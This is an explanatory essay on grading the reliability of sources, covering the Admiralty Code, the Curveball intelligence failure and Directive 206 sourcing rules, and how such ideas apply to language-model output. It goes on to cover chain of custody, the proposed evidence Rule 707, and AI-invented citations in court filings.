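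Samet's captains had given the number much more weight. Kelly and colleagues suggest that his realistic scenarios may explain this, since their own participants had only the grades to go on. The wording may also have contributed. In Samet's time, grade 1 was "confirmed by other sources", which implies further evidence. The 2025 participants saw the label from newer NATO doctrine, "completely credible", which could be just somebody's opinion.

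The results on consistency are harder to interpret. A 2023 study by Mandel and others found that people repeat their judgements more consistently when the letter and number agree, as in A1, than when they conflict, as in A5. In the new experiment, analysts were most consistent on the grades in between, such as A3, and least consistent on full matches. The public were also most consistent on the in-between grades, though only the difference from conflicting grades was statistically significant. When the team rescored the 2023 data with their new formula, the advantage of matching grades disappeared from those results too.

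The results depend heavily on the formula used to measure error. Matching grades such as A1 and E5 tend to get ratings near the ends of the slider. The 2023 formula produced smaller errors there, which made matching grades look better than they should, while the new formula makes them look slightly worse. C3 gives the fairest comparison because it is a matching grade that gets ratings near the middle. In the 2023 data, people rated C3 more consistently than E1 but not clearly more consistently than A5, and Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

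The similarity between the two groups is probably more useful to anyone designing a grading scheme. Analysts and the public read the grades in much the same way, so working in intelligence did not seem to help much, though Kelly and colleagues note that an experienced analyst may have little experience with the code itself. In both groups, people who thought the information more accurate were more willing to use it, whatever the grade.

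### Irwin and Mandel's critique, and the case for a short code

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel published a critique of the code in 2019, which *From Unreliable Sources* quotes at length. They object that labels such as "usually reliable" are too vague, which is consistent with the spread of answers from Samet's captains. They also suspect that B2 is popular because it is an "accountability sweet spot" that makes a report sound valuable without making the officer who graded it sound overconfident.

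They also object that a single letter can't show that a source is good on one subject and poor on another. It also doesn't distinguish a witness from someone repeating a witness's story, or show whether the source was competent to judge what they saw. *From Unreliable Sources* uses a small calculation to show why second-hand reports need separate treatment. If a story reaches an informant with a reliability of 0.5 and the informant passes it on with a reliability of 0.9, the whole chain has a reliability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but an officer who graded only the informant would probably write A or B.

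Irwin and Mandel's alternative is a list of questions for analysts to ask themselves whenever they evaluate information. *From Unreliable Sources* gives such questions, about the source's biases and motives, what the source expected to see, and what they think the officer wants to hear. In 2024 Mandel and Irwin also suggested combining judgements from many people.

Others would change the scale. Samet proposed a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on everything known about it, with the source's record kept in a separate file. A 70% chance is less ambiguous than "probably true", but he expected officers to have trouble choosing numbers accurate enough that about 70 of every 100 reports marked 70% prove true. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) uses formal logic to sort messages into descriptive categories. Kelly and colleagues mention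 a related grid by Icard, which classifies sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest and content as true, indeterminate or false. The grid describes each of the nine combinations in words, so readers don't have to work out what they mean.

The short code still has a good deal in its favour. Samet's captains disagreed about probabilities but ranked the grades alike, and a ranking is enough for someone deciding which of 200 reports to read first. *Source Reliability*, a practitioner's guide for analysts of cyber threats, describes the notation as a prompt for review and not as mathematics. By that standard, the spread in the captains' estimates matters less. Two characters also fit into a summary more easily than a page of answers, and they preserve the distinction between source and information that Samet's single number would lose. A reader who sees "50%" can't tell whether a trusted source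 has made a surprising claim or an unknown source has made an ordinary one. An officer would ask the trusted source how they know, but would first need to find out who the unknown source is.

Lists of questions have also done poorly in at least one trial. Samet reports a study by Baker and Mace in which officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the school's answer about 15% of the time, and a different number about 49% of the time. A diagram that led them through simple questions did not improve their choices. Irwin and Mandel's questions might do better, since the diagram only steered officers towards a grade, but it would be rash to assume so. An organisation could also keep the answers to the questions in a file and put the grade on the report.

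### Why "confirmed by other sources" depends on independence

Agreement between two reports is much weaker evidence when one may be a copy of the other. Suppose officers collect 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true. A source reports each true claim with probability 0.8 and each false claim with probability 0.2, so on average it reports 160 of the 200 true claims and 160 of the 800 false ones. One report therefore raises the chance that a claim is true from 20% to 50%.

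What a second report adds depends on where it came from:

| The second report | True claims with both reports | False claims with both reports | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, from an equally good source | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| A copy of the first | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Has an even chance of being a copy | 144 | 96 | 60% |

An independent source reports 80% of the 160 true claims that remain and 20% of the 160 false ones, which removes most of the errors. A copyist repeats all 320 claims, so no errors are removed. Each count in the last row is the average of the two counts above it. In that row, 144 of the 240 claims with both reports are true, so the chance that such a claim is true is 60%.

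The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds start at 1 to 4, and each independent report multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which gives 1 to 1 after one report and 4 to 1 after two. A copy leaves the odds unchanged, so ten copies of the first report would leave the probability at 50%. A second report with an even chance of being a copy multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the probability after two reports from 80% to about 75%.

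*STANAG 2511* allows an officer to use grade 1 only if it is certain that the report has a different origin. Otherwise, the best possible grade is 2. A report's origin can be hard to establish. Someone who read zu Guttenberg's extra "Wilhelm" in Bild and again on Spiegel Online would have been tempted to write 1, because neither showed that the name came from Wikipedia. The clerk's check in the library wouldn't earn a 1 either. The monthly totals presumably came from the same door counter as the log, so comparing them rules out a copying error but not a faulty counter.

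When sources are independent, their agreement can be strong evidence even if each is poor. *From Unreliable Sources* describes an analyst who asks someone for a seven-digit code. The person doesn't remember it and blurts out a guess. A second person, equally unsure, blurts out the same seven digits. The chance of two random guesses matching is one in ten million, so the analyst should look for another explanation. Perhaps both people half-remembered the right code, or perhaps both were thinking of a well-known taxi number. If the analyst can rule out the taxi number and similar explanations, the two reports together produce knowledge, even though each is nearly worthless alone.

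Grade 1 fits awkwardly at the top of the scale because it describes evidence from other sources, while grades 3 to 5 describe how plausible the report seemed beforehand. Samet asked what an officer should do when several sources confirm the same highly improbable report. By the definitions, it could be both a 1 and a 5.

### Grading a language model

The studies above did not test the code on language models, so applying it to one is analysis and not a finding of theirs.

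Suppose a company wants to grade the answers that a language model gives its researchers. A single grade for the model would hide large differences between subjects, because a model may be excellent on widely discussed facts and poor on obscure ones. Samet suggested that for busy human sources, it might be worth keeping separate reliability ratings for different categories of information. Doing the same for the model would help.

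The letter would also have to apply to a particular version. Under *STANAG 2511* a source that nobody has used before gets an F, so strictly speaking each new version of a model would start at F. That seems too cautious if the previous version did well, but an update can make a model worse at one task while improving its average. Access to a search engine can change the answers as much as a new version does. A useful record would therefore give the model's name and version, the date, the kind of task and whether the model could search. For a new model on an unfamiliar subject, F6 is the right grade. But if staff put F6 on everything, it will help readers no more than B2 did in the 1968 exercise.

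A model's reliability is easier to test than an informant's. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that analysts can rarely work out what share of a human source's claims were true, because there are too few comparable claims. A company can ask a model 500 questions with known answers in an afternoon, though the score is a track record only for similar questions. *From Unreliable Sources* also warns that an adversary can build up a source's record with true but trivial reports before planting one harmful lie. The same pattern can occur unintentionally with a model if easy questions raise its score and the company then relies on it for a hard one.

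When a model summarises a document, both the model and the document need a grade. A faithful summary of a doubtful web page is still doubtful. The multiplication used for second-hand reports also applies to these summaries.

Confirmation is a bigger problem than reliability. Someone who asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT about bixonimania in 2024 could have received three matching reports of a disease that one team had invented. Two models may share training text, or run similar searches and read the same page, and their users usually can't tell. Grade 1 requires certainty that the second report has a separate origin, and hardly anyone could be certain of that when the report is another model's answer. So agreement between models would justify a 2 at most. The same doubt arises when one model checks another's work.

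Disagreement between models can be easier to interpret than agreement. Three chatbots gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, so at least two had to be wrong. If they had all given the same title, it would have been unlikely, as with the seven-digit code, that each had guessed it separately. They might all have found the right title or all drawn on the same mistaken page, and somebody would have to look up the dissertation to find out which.

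## Sourcing rules for US intelligence reports, and how they treat AI

A poor grade protects readers only while it stays attached to the report. In May 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected reports from human sources for the Pentagon, issued a notice that one of its Iraqi sources was a fabricator. Analysts began using his information again in July. By October it was part of the evidence for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, which concluded that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, also relied on him in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence of the plants.

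### Warnings that did not reach the estimate

The fabricator had supplied only one report on the plants. Nearly 100 others came from an Iraqi chemical engineer with the codename Curveball, who was seeking asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, but would not let American officers interview him. He too had made his story up. The agencies had received warnings about both men:

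| Warning | Where it was | Why it did not change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2001: a wall blocks the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took | Satellite images and comments from two foreign services | Analysts thought Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
| April 2002: Curveball sometimes behaves like a fabricator | A foreign service's message to the CIA | CIA analysts read it but still trusted his technical detail |
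| May 2002: the other source is a fabricator | A separate notice from Defense HUMINT | Nobody recalled his report or attached the notice to it |
| Autumn 2002: Curveball may be a fabricator | A lunch conversation, and later CIA emails | The estimate was about to go to press, and the CIA officer who heard the warning did not know how much depended on Curveball |

The May 2002 notice is the clearest case of a record failing, because an analyst who opened the fabricator's report saw no warning. To avoid using the report, the analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to review Powell's speech but didn't realise that the information under discussion came from that source.

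People disagree about who was told of the doubts about Curveball. The CIA officer who had the lunch conversation says he warned the agency's deputy director before the speech, and mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before. Tenet and the deputy director deny this. There is no evidence that anyone told Powell.

Nobody had taken responsibility for judging Curveball himself, either. Defense HUMINT thought its job was only to pass on his reports, and left it to the analysts who read them to judge him. They could judge whether his designs would work, but could not test his motives or find out whether he had been where he said. The estimate then described him as a defector whom the agencies had "deemed credible". The analysts apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it as a judgement of the man. The Admiralty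 Code's two characters are meant to prevent this confusion.

The estimate also attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, there were three sources with one report each, and one of them was the fabricator. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents, but in September 2002 Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. The agencies had received some new evidence in between, most of it from Curveball, but it did not justify the firmer wording.

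The error also spread to assessments of chemical weapons. Analysts had been moving towards the view that Iraq had few of these weapons, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds. They reasoned that a country hiding one programme was probably hiding the other. Their new confidence rested on a source who had told them nothing about chemical weapons, and a reader of the chemical assessment would have had trouble finding that out.

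The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and formally recalled his reports two months later. The assessments and briefings that had used those reports still needed correcting, but the agencies had no system for tracking which ones relied on which reports, so they could not simply list them.

### The four parts of Directive 206

In 2005, a presidential commission that investigated the failure recommended that every finished assessment include citations its readers could follow. The agencies' common rule on sourcing followed in 2007. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public index from the Federation of American Scientists, dates the current version, Intelligence Community Directive 206, to 22 January 2015. The directive, titled *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the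 agencies.

The directive describes four ways to present sources, and asks analysts to combine them. This invented example leaves out the security markings that a real one would have:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Judgement in the report | The dam at Orlu has probably stopped releasing water at night (notes 1 and 2). |
| Source reference citation, note 1 | Embassy report 0417, "Conditions at Orlu", 3 March, page 2 |
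| Source descriptor, note 1 | An engineer who works at the dam. Accurate so far. Hopes for a visa. |
| Source reference citation, note 2 | Orlu Courier, "River low again", 5 March, page 1 |
| Source descriptor, note 2 | Names no source. The reporter may have spoken to the same engineer. |
| Appended reference citation | A 2019 survey of the dam, included because it explains how the gates work |
| Source summary statement | The judgement rests mainly on one engineer. The newspaper agrees with him but may not be independent. We have no readings from the river gauge. |

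A source reference citation resembles an ordinary footnote but follows stricter rules. Analysts must add one wherever a judgement depends on a source, so that readers can see which statements would lose support if the source proved unreliable. Each citation needs an identifier that leads to exactly one document. It should also point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who read about the embassy report in a summary should cite the report itself.

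The source descriptor gives reasons for trusting or doubting the source, such as access, motive, expertise or the age of the information. An ordinary footnote to report 0417 would not include the fact that the engineer wants a visa. The grade B2 is shorter but gives no reasons.

Appended reference citations are optional and cover background material that does not support the judgement. Analysts must explain why each one is included, and ODNI forbids adding them merely to show how much research was done. In the example, the reader can tell that the 2019 survey is not evidence about what the dam is doing now. In an ordinary list of references, it would look like a third source.

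The source summary statement covers the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources, which ones matter most, and where they support or contradict each other. The 2002 estimate needed this part most. Powell could have learned from one sentence that the judgement on mobile plants rested almost entirely on a man whom no American agency could question. ODNI requires the numbered citations but only "strongly encourages" these statements. A hundred separate endnotes to Curveball's reports would have met the citation requirement and might have looked like a lot of evidence.

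Directive 206 requires analysts to take the descriptor of an intelligence source from the source document and explain any substantial change. This keeps them from making a weak source sound stronger, without saying so, when they pass its information on. The rule might not have exposed the fabricator, though, because in July 2002 the source document contained no warning to copy. For analysts to see such a warning, somebody has to attach the notice to the original report, as Defense HUMINT later began to do.

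Citations help when a report is recalled, because a search for its identifier can find the assessments that cite it. The 2005 commission wanted a system that would automatically flag the recall in those assessments, as legal databases have long done for court rulings. ODNI's *Policies* lists a 2020 memorandum on standards and procedures for revised or recalled intelligence products.

Better citations also probably would not have changed the analysts' minds about Curveball. They knew about the wall and about the foreign service's doubts, and had an explanation for each. If they had written his descriptor, it would probably have been favourable. But a reader who shared fewer of their assumptions could have asked why nobody had met him.

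### What to record about an AI tool

Directive 206 does not specifically address AI. ODNI did so on 2 December 2024 in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which covers public information, commercial data and the intelligence that analysts derive from them. It replaced a 2017 version that Federal News Network describes as not public. The earlier version did not mention AI, according to a guide by Pangea Research.

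The standard treats an AI tool as a source. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for analysts, gives the details to record:

- the name of the tool or system
- measures of its performance, such as precision and recall
- where its training data came from
- the model's version and relevant settings

For a generative system, the prompt matters too. Babel Street, which sells software for this kind of work, reproduces the standard's example of a descriptor in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*. The example names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and includes the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic.

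An analyst who had a model summarise 60 local news stories about the Orlu dam might write, "Summary by TalkXYZ, version 3.1, 6 March, from 60 articles on file. Prompt: List every change in the water level that these articles report." Including the prompt lets readers check whether it was leading. A request for evidence that the dam had stopped releasing water, for example, could easily produce a one-sided answer. The source of the training data is harder to record than the version or the prompt, because developers of commercial models often publish little about it. The analyst may have to write "unknown".

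The rule about citing the most original source also applies here. If the summary mentions a low water level on 4 March, the analyst should cite the article that reported it. Citing only the summary would leave the reader one step away from the evidence.

A tool's performance figures can mislead readers if an endnote cites them without describing the test data. Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose a program that looks for missile launchers in satellite images finds 80% of them and mistakes 1% of ordinary trucks for launchers. In a test with 1,000 of each, it raises 800 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision is about 99%. An analyst then uses it on a region with 10 launchers and 10,000 trucks. With the same error rates, it raises 8 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision is about 7%. The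 cited 99% is accurate for the test, but any particular alarm in this region is probably false.

When a company sells data it did not create, the citation under the standard should state who created the data, where the original is stored, and what the company changed or added, as Pangea Research explains. A reader could then find out whether two commercial databases that agree about a ship's position both bought it from the same tracking firm.

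How much sourcing detail an analyst must give depends on the product. A full assessment needs citations with descriptors, a daily news digest must identify its sources in less depth, and internal research files need only good labelling. This saves effort where few people will see the work. But if an AI summary sits in an internal file without a formal citation and a colleague later uses it in an assessment, it may be hard to find out which prompt produced it.

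### Keeping the source, and checking it

Because web pages change and chat sessions disappear, ODNI's directive also requires the agency to keep, for at least a year, a record of any source that changes or is short-lived. If an assessment is meant to hold for a stated period, the agency keeps the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. The agency could therefore discard the records behind a ten-year forecast after five years.

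Standard 206-01 applies the one-year minimum to public and commercial sources that change rapidly and helped to shape the conclusions. It also calls for the most permanent address available. A chatbot's answer would seem to count as rapidly changing, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day. Saving only the prompt would let a reader repeat the question but not see what the analyst saw. Agencies usually keep the assessments themselves longer, often permanently, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

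None of these entries records whether the AI tool's output is true. Pangea Research, Zubic and Babel Street all describe how to cite a tool, but none mentions a duty to check its answer against other evidence. Directive 206 doesn't require that check for any source. The closest rules concern the quality of sources. Analysts must describe a source's credibility, and ODNI's *ICD 203* extends this requirement to data and methods. Federal News Network reports that agencies must minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data under the standard. An analyst can still evaluate a model as generally good and pass on one of its mistakes.

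The descriptor in the Beijing example records the platform and the request for National Geographic citations, but not whether the articles exist or support the text. In the terms used for the library's figures, it records provenance but not verification status. Adding that status would take a single line, such as "analyst compared all dates with the cited articles; two corrected", or "none".

ODNI expects people to supervise AI. Chris Rasmussen, its senior adviser on open-source intelligence, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that "you just can't outsource this out to a machine" and that people have to do their part. But an assessment can meet the citation rules even if they don't.

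In the same article, another ODNI official, Jason Barrett, called the standard the first of several updates. The Federation of American Scientists' index still gives the December 2024 version as the latest, and also lists a general directive on artificial intelligence, number 505, from 17 January 2025. ODNI has since announced that it is reviewing its policies for compliance with "Executive direction", so the rules may change. Checking is still an open problem. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from an Air Force intelligence staff, is about how to verify that a language model's summaries trace back to their sources.

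### Time and secrecy

Good sourcing takes time. If each citation with its descriptor takes five minutes, an assessment with 40 of them needs more than three extra hours. ODNI therefore tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists and lets agencies apply for exemptions for whole types of product. In a crisis, agencies can send out an assessment without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The delay is sensible, but a reader may have acted on the first version by then and will have little reason to read the second.

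Sourcing adds less work than it seems to, because analysts generally had to list their sources for internal reviewers even before 2005. Some of the resistance may have come from analysts' worry that readers with access to the sources would second-guess them, which the commission didn't consider a bad thing. AI tools may reduce the work further, since software can automatically log the version, settings and prompt, but it can't automatically supply a judgement about whether the answer deserves trust.

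Secrecy is the harder problem, because the details that help a reader judge a source can also identify him. In early 2003 CIA officers warned colleagues to conceal where Curveball's information came from, since exposure could get his family in Iraq killed. The precaution was reasonable, even though they were wrong about his story. But it also meant that the CIA shared messages about his erratic behaviour only with its own analysts, so analysts at other agencies were less able to question his reports.

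Directive 206 allows analysts to drop parts of a citation that are more highly classified than the text it supports, as long as readers with the right clearance can still find the source. The identifier may be all that remains in a copy with a lower classification, so someone without access to the system knows that a source exists, but not whether it is an intercepted call or a newspaper. ODNI removes the sourcing altogether from versions meant for the public.

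ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) tells analysts to use the least classified report when several contain similar information of similar credibility, which lets more people follow the citation. But that report may summarize a more highly classified one, and then the advice conflicts with the rule to cite the most original source. An analyst who cites the summary should at least make sure that agencies don't later count the two reports as separate evidence.

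## Chain of custody and machine-generated evidence in court

A citation can lead a reader to a document, but it can't prove that the document in court is the one the police found. If someone disputes that, lawyers answer with a chain of custody, a continuous record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. The practice is older than computers and works well for physical evidence such as knives and drug samples. Investigators have adapted it to digital files. US courts now also have to deal with the output of AI systems, and even a perfect chain of custody gives little reason to believe that the output is accurate.

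### A laptop, from seizure to trial

Suppose detectives suspect an accountant of stealing from a client and take a laptop from her office. Police forces differ in their forms, but the log might look like this:

| When | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, 10:15 | Detective | Photographed the laptop, noted its serial number, labelled it item 7 and sealed it in a bag |
| 4 March, 13:40 | Detective to evidence clerk | Handed over item 7, seal intact |
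| 6 March, 09:05 | Evidence clerk to examiner | Handed over item 7, seal intact |
| 6 March, 09:30 | Examiner | Broke the seal, copied the drive and recorded the copy's hash |
| 6 March, 16:20 | Examiner to evidence clerk | Returned item 7 under a new seal, with the master copy |
| 12 November, 11:00 | Examiner | Computed the master copy's hash again for the trial; it matches |

The examiner's copy, called an image, contains everything on the drive, including the remains of deleted files. To make it, she connects the drive through a write blocker, which lets her computer read the drive but not change it. She leaves the master image alone and analyzes a second copy. The hashes from March and November match, so the master image has not changed since she made it.

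The hash can't reveal changes made in the two days before that. If somebody had opened the laptop in the evidence room on 5 March and added a spreadsheet, the image would include the spreadsheet and the hashes would still match. The court depends on the seals and signatures for those two days. The log matters much less after 6 March, provided the examiner noted the first hash somewhere a tamperer couldn't reach.

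### What a gap in the chain does

Suppose an evidence clerk forgot to sign for a laptop, so nobody can account for where it was that night. The judge has to decide whether the laptop is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. If the judge admits it, the jurors decide its weight, meaning how much to rely on it.

To have an item admitted under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. A detective who recognises the serial number and an unbroken seal would normally be enough, and the defence could still challenge the evidence over the missing night. The Supreme Court observed in Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts, a 2009 drug case, that gaps in the chain normally affect the weight of evidence and not its admissibility. A judge can still exclude an item if the gap is bad enough. Courts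 tend to be stricter about items that look alike, such as bags of white powder, because the log may be all that connects a particular bag to the defendant.

Since 2017, two further rules have let parties avoid calling a technician to explain routine steps. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy of digital data matches the original, usually after comparing their hashes. Rule 902(13) allows a similar certificate for a record produced by an accurate electronic process, such as a server's log of who signed in and when. The other side gets notice and can object.

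Both certificates concern authenticity, meaning that the item is what the party says it is, and do not show that its contents are true. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, quotes the official note to Rule 902(13), under which a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". If the accountant typed false figures into a spreadsheet, every copy with a matching hash has the same false figures. The chain of custody can show the jury that the spreadsheet came from her laptop, but the jury would need other evidence, such as bank statements, to find out whether the money moved.

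*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established whether the informant used AI. Because the material was fabricated before the government received it, even a flawless chain of custody would have shown only that it had not been altered since.

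The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of a rule for alleged AI fabrications, Rule 901(c). Someone who alleges that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence of that. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. According to Brinsa, the committee's reporter has proposed a list of grounds for such a challenge, including a missing original file, inconsistent timestamps and custody gaps that gave someone a chance to tamper. Custody gaps now mostly affect how much weight an item is given, but under these proposals they could help to keep it out of evidence.

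The committee is in no hurry. When the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026, only 15 of the 931 who replied had seen anyone challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. The committee learned of the Texas case only because one judge mentioned it in a reply.

### Proposed Rule 707

Facial recognition shows why authenticity is not enough for AI output. An officer might run a photograph through a program that returns the defendant's name, then testify about the match without knowing how the program works. A Rule 902(13) certificate could show that the result came from the program, but whether the program matches faces accurately is a separate question.

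Under Rule 702, a human expert's testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. An expert who relies on an AI tool has to meet the same test, but it isn't clear that the rule applies if a party offers AI output without an expert. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

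The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. In May 2025 it voted 8–1 to seek public comment on the rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft it published that August applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if the same content would count as expert testimony from a witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

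The proposed rule drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. The committee has since switched to "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". This definition excludes printouts but, on its face, still seems to include a phone's route planner.

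The Washington Legal Foundation also warned that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. A related worry is that the rule would help parties do without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replying that "the status quo already allows this". She seems to be right about the existing rules, though an explicit procedure could still make the practice look more respectable. The committee's revised draft largely addresses the worry by ordinarily requiring an expert to explain how the system produced its result. A judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.

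People also disagree about whether the problem exists yet. One witness in a packet of testimony from U.S. Courts (2026) searched the case law in January 2026 and found no example of anyone offering a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be accurate, because the witness looked for generative AI, while the rule would also cover older tools such as facial recognition, and many trial rulings never appear in a published opinion.

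Bellin would instead use the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. He wants to extend it to what an AI system "told" them, and to admit only the statements that fall under existing exceptions. The committee considers hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That is a fair objection to relying on cross-examination, but Bellin mainly wants the rule to keep statements out. The rule would cover the officer's ChatGPT testimony without anyone having to decide whether it resembles an expert opinion.

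The committee's draft note on Rule 707 lists what a judge should find out about an AI tool, and the list is useful outside court too. It covers whether anyone has tested the tool in circumstances like those of the case, whether its training data represent the people concerned, which records it keeps and deletes, whether somebody can reproduce the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. A program that nobody can explain could still pass if validation studies showed a low error rate.

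Rule 707 was not in force in late 2026. On 7 May the committee decided not to advance it and to consult technical experts in the autumn. The revised version would need a new round of public comment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee met in Boston on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes. Bellin's abstract says the proposal did not survive the comment period, which is a little too final because the committee kept a revised draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

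### Two judges withdraw their orders

In the summer of 2025 two federal judges issued rulings that contained errors made by AI. Julien Neals's 30 June opinion in a New Jersey securities case against CorMedix attributed invented quotations to the defendants. On 20 July Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who appear nowhere in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

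Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked both judges for an explanation. In his reply, Neals (2025) blames a law school intern who used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) says a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information on the docket, the court's official list of filings.

Both judges normally put every draft through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but both say an early draft went onto the docket without that review. In their letters, they describe the lapse in almost identical sentences, so the wording probably has a common origin. Neither mentions a mark on the file that would have shown the person posting it which checks the draft had been through. If posting had required a signed line such as "citations checked against Westlaw", a draft without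 that line would have stood out. We can't tell whether the review would have caught every error, because neither draft went through it.

Neals had banned generative AI from research and drafting, but only verbally. He has since put the ban in writing and strengthened his review policy. Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review each draft before he sees it, and his staff print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printouts are a better safeguard than a ban because a missing one is easy to notice, and a reviewer with the case in hand can check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A ban works only if people obey it, and Neals's intern had already broken both his spoken rule and the law school's policy.

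It also goes against what many judges do. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reports a Northwestern University survey in which 60% of responding federal judges had used AI for their judicial work. Eleven days after Wingate's order, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent out interim guidance that permits AI but recommends that users independently verify all of its output and consider whether to disclose that they used it.

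Both judges removed the faulty rulings from public view because they feared someone might cite them. Grassley wanted the originals back on the docket so the public could see what had happened. The Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary chairman wants answers over Wingate’s alleged use of AI* reports that Wingate backdated his replacement as if it were the original. Wingate answers that the docket notes the replacement, that the clerk's office is keeping a copy, and that the first order survives as an exhibit to a later motion. Neals's final opinion mentions the withdrawn draft in a footnote. The judges' fear was reasonable, but they could have left the originals on the docket with every page marked "withdrawn".

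### Counting invented citations in filings

Lawyers had been making similar mistakes for two years. In Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. After the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record. A search of any independent legal database would have shown within minutes that the cases did not exist.

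Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It grew from 690 cases in mid-December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

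Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts court decisions, though people often quote its total as a number of filings. He includes a case if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The total leaves out invented citations that both the judge and the other side missed, as well as cases he hasn't come across. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

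The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. Some of the drop may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. The four figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database held only 690 in mid-December, so Charlotin must have added roughly 250 older decisions since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

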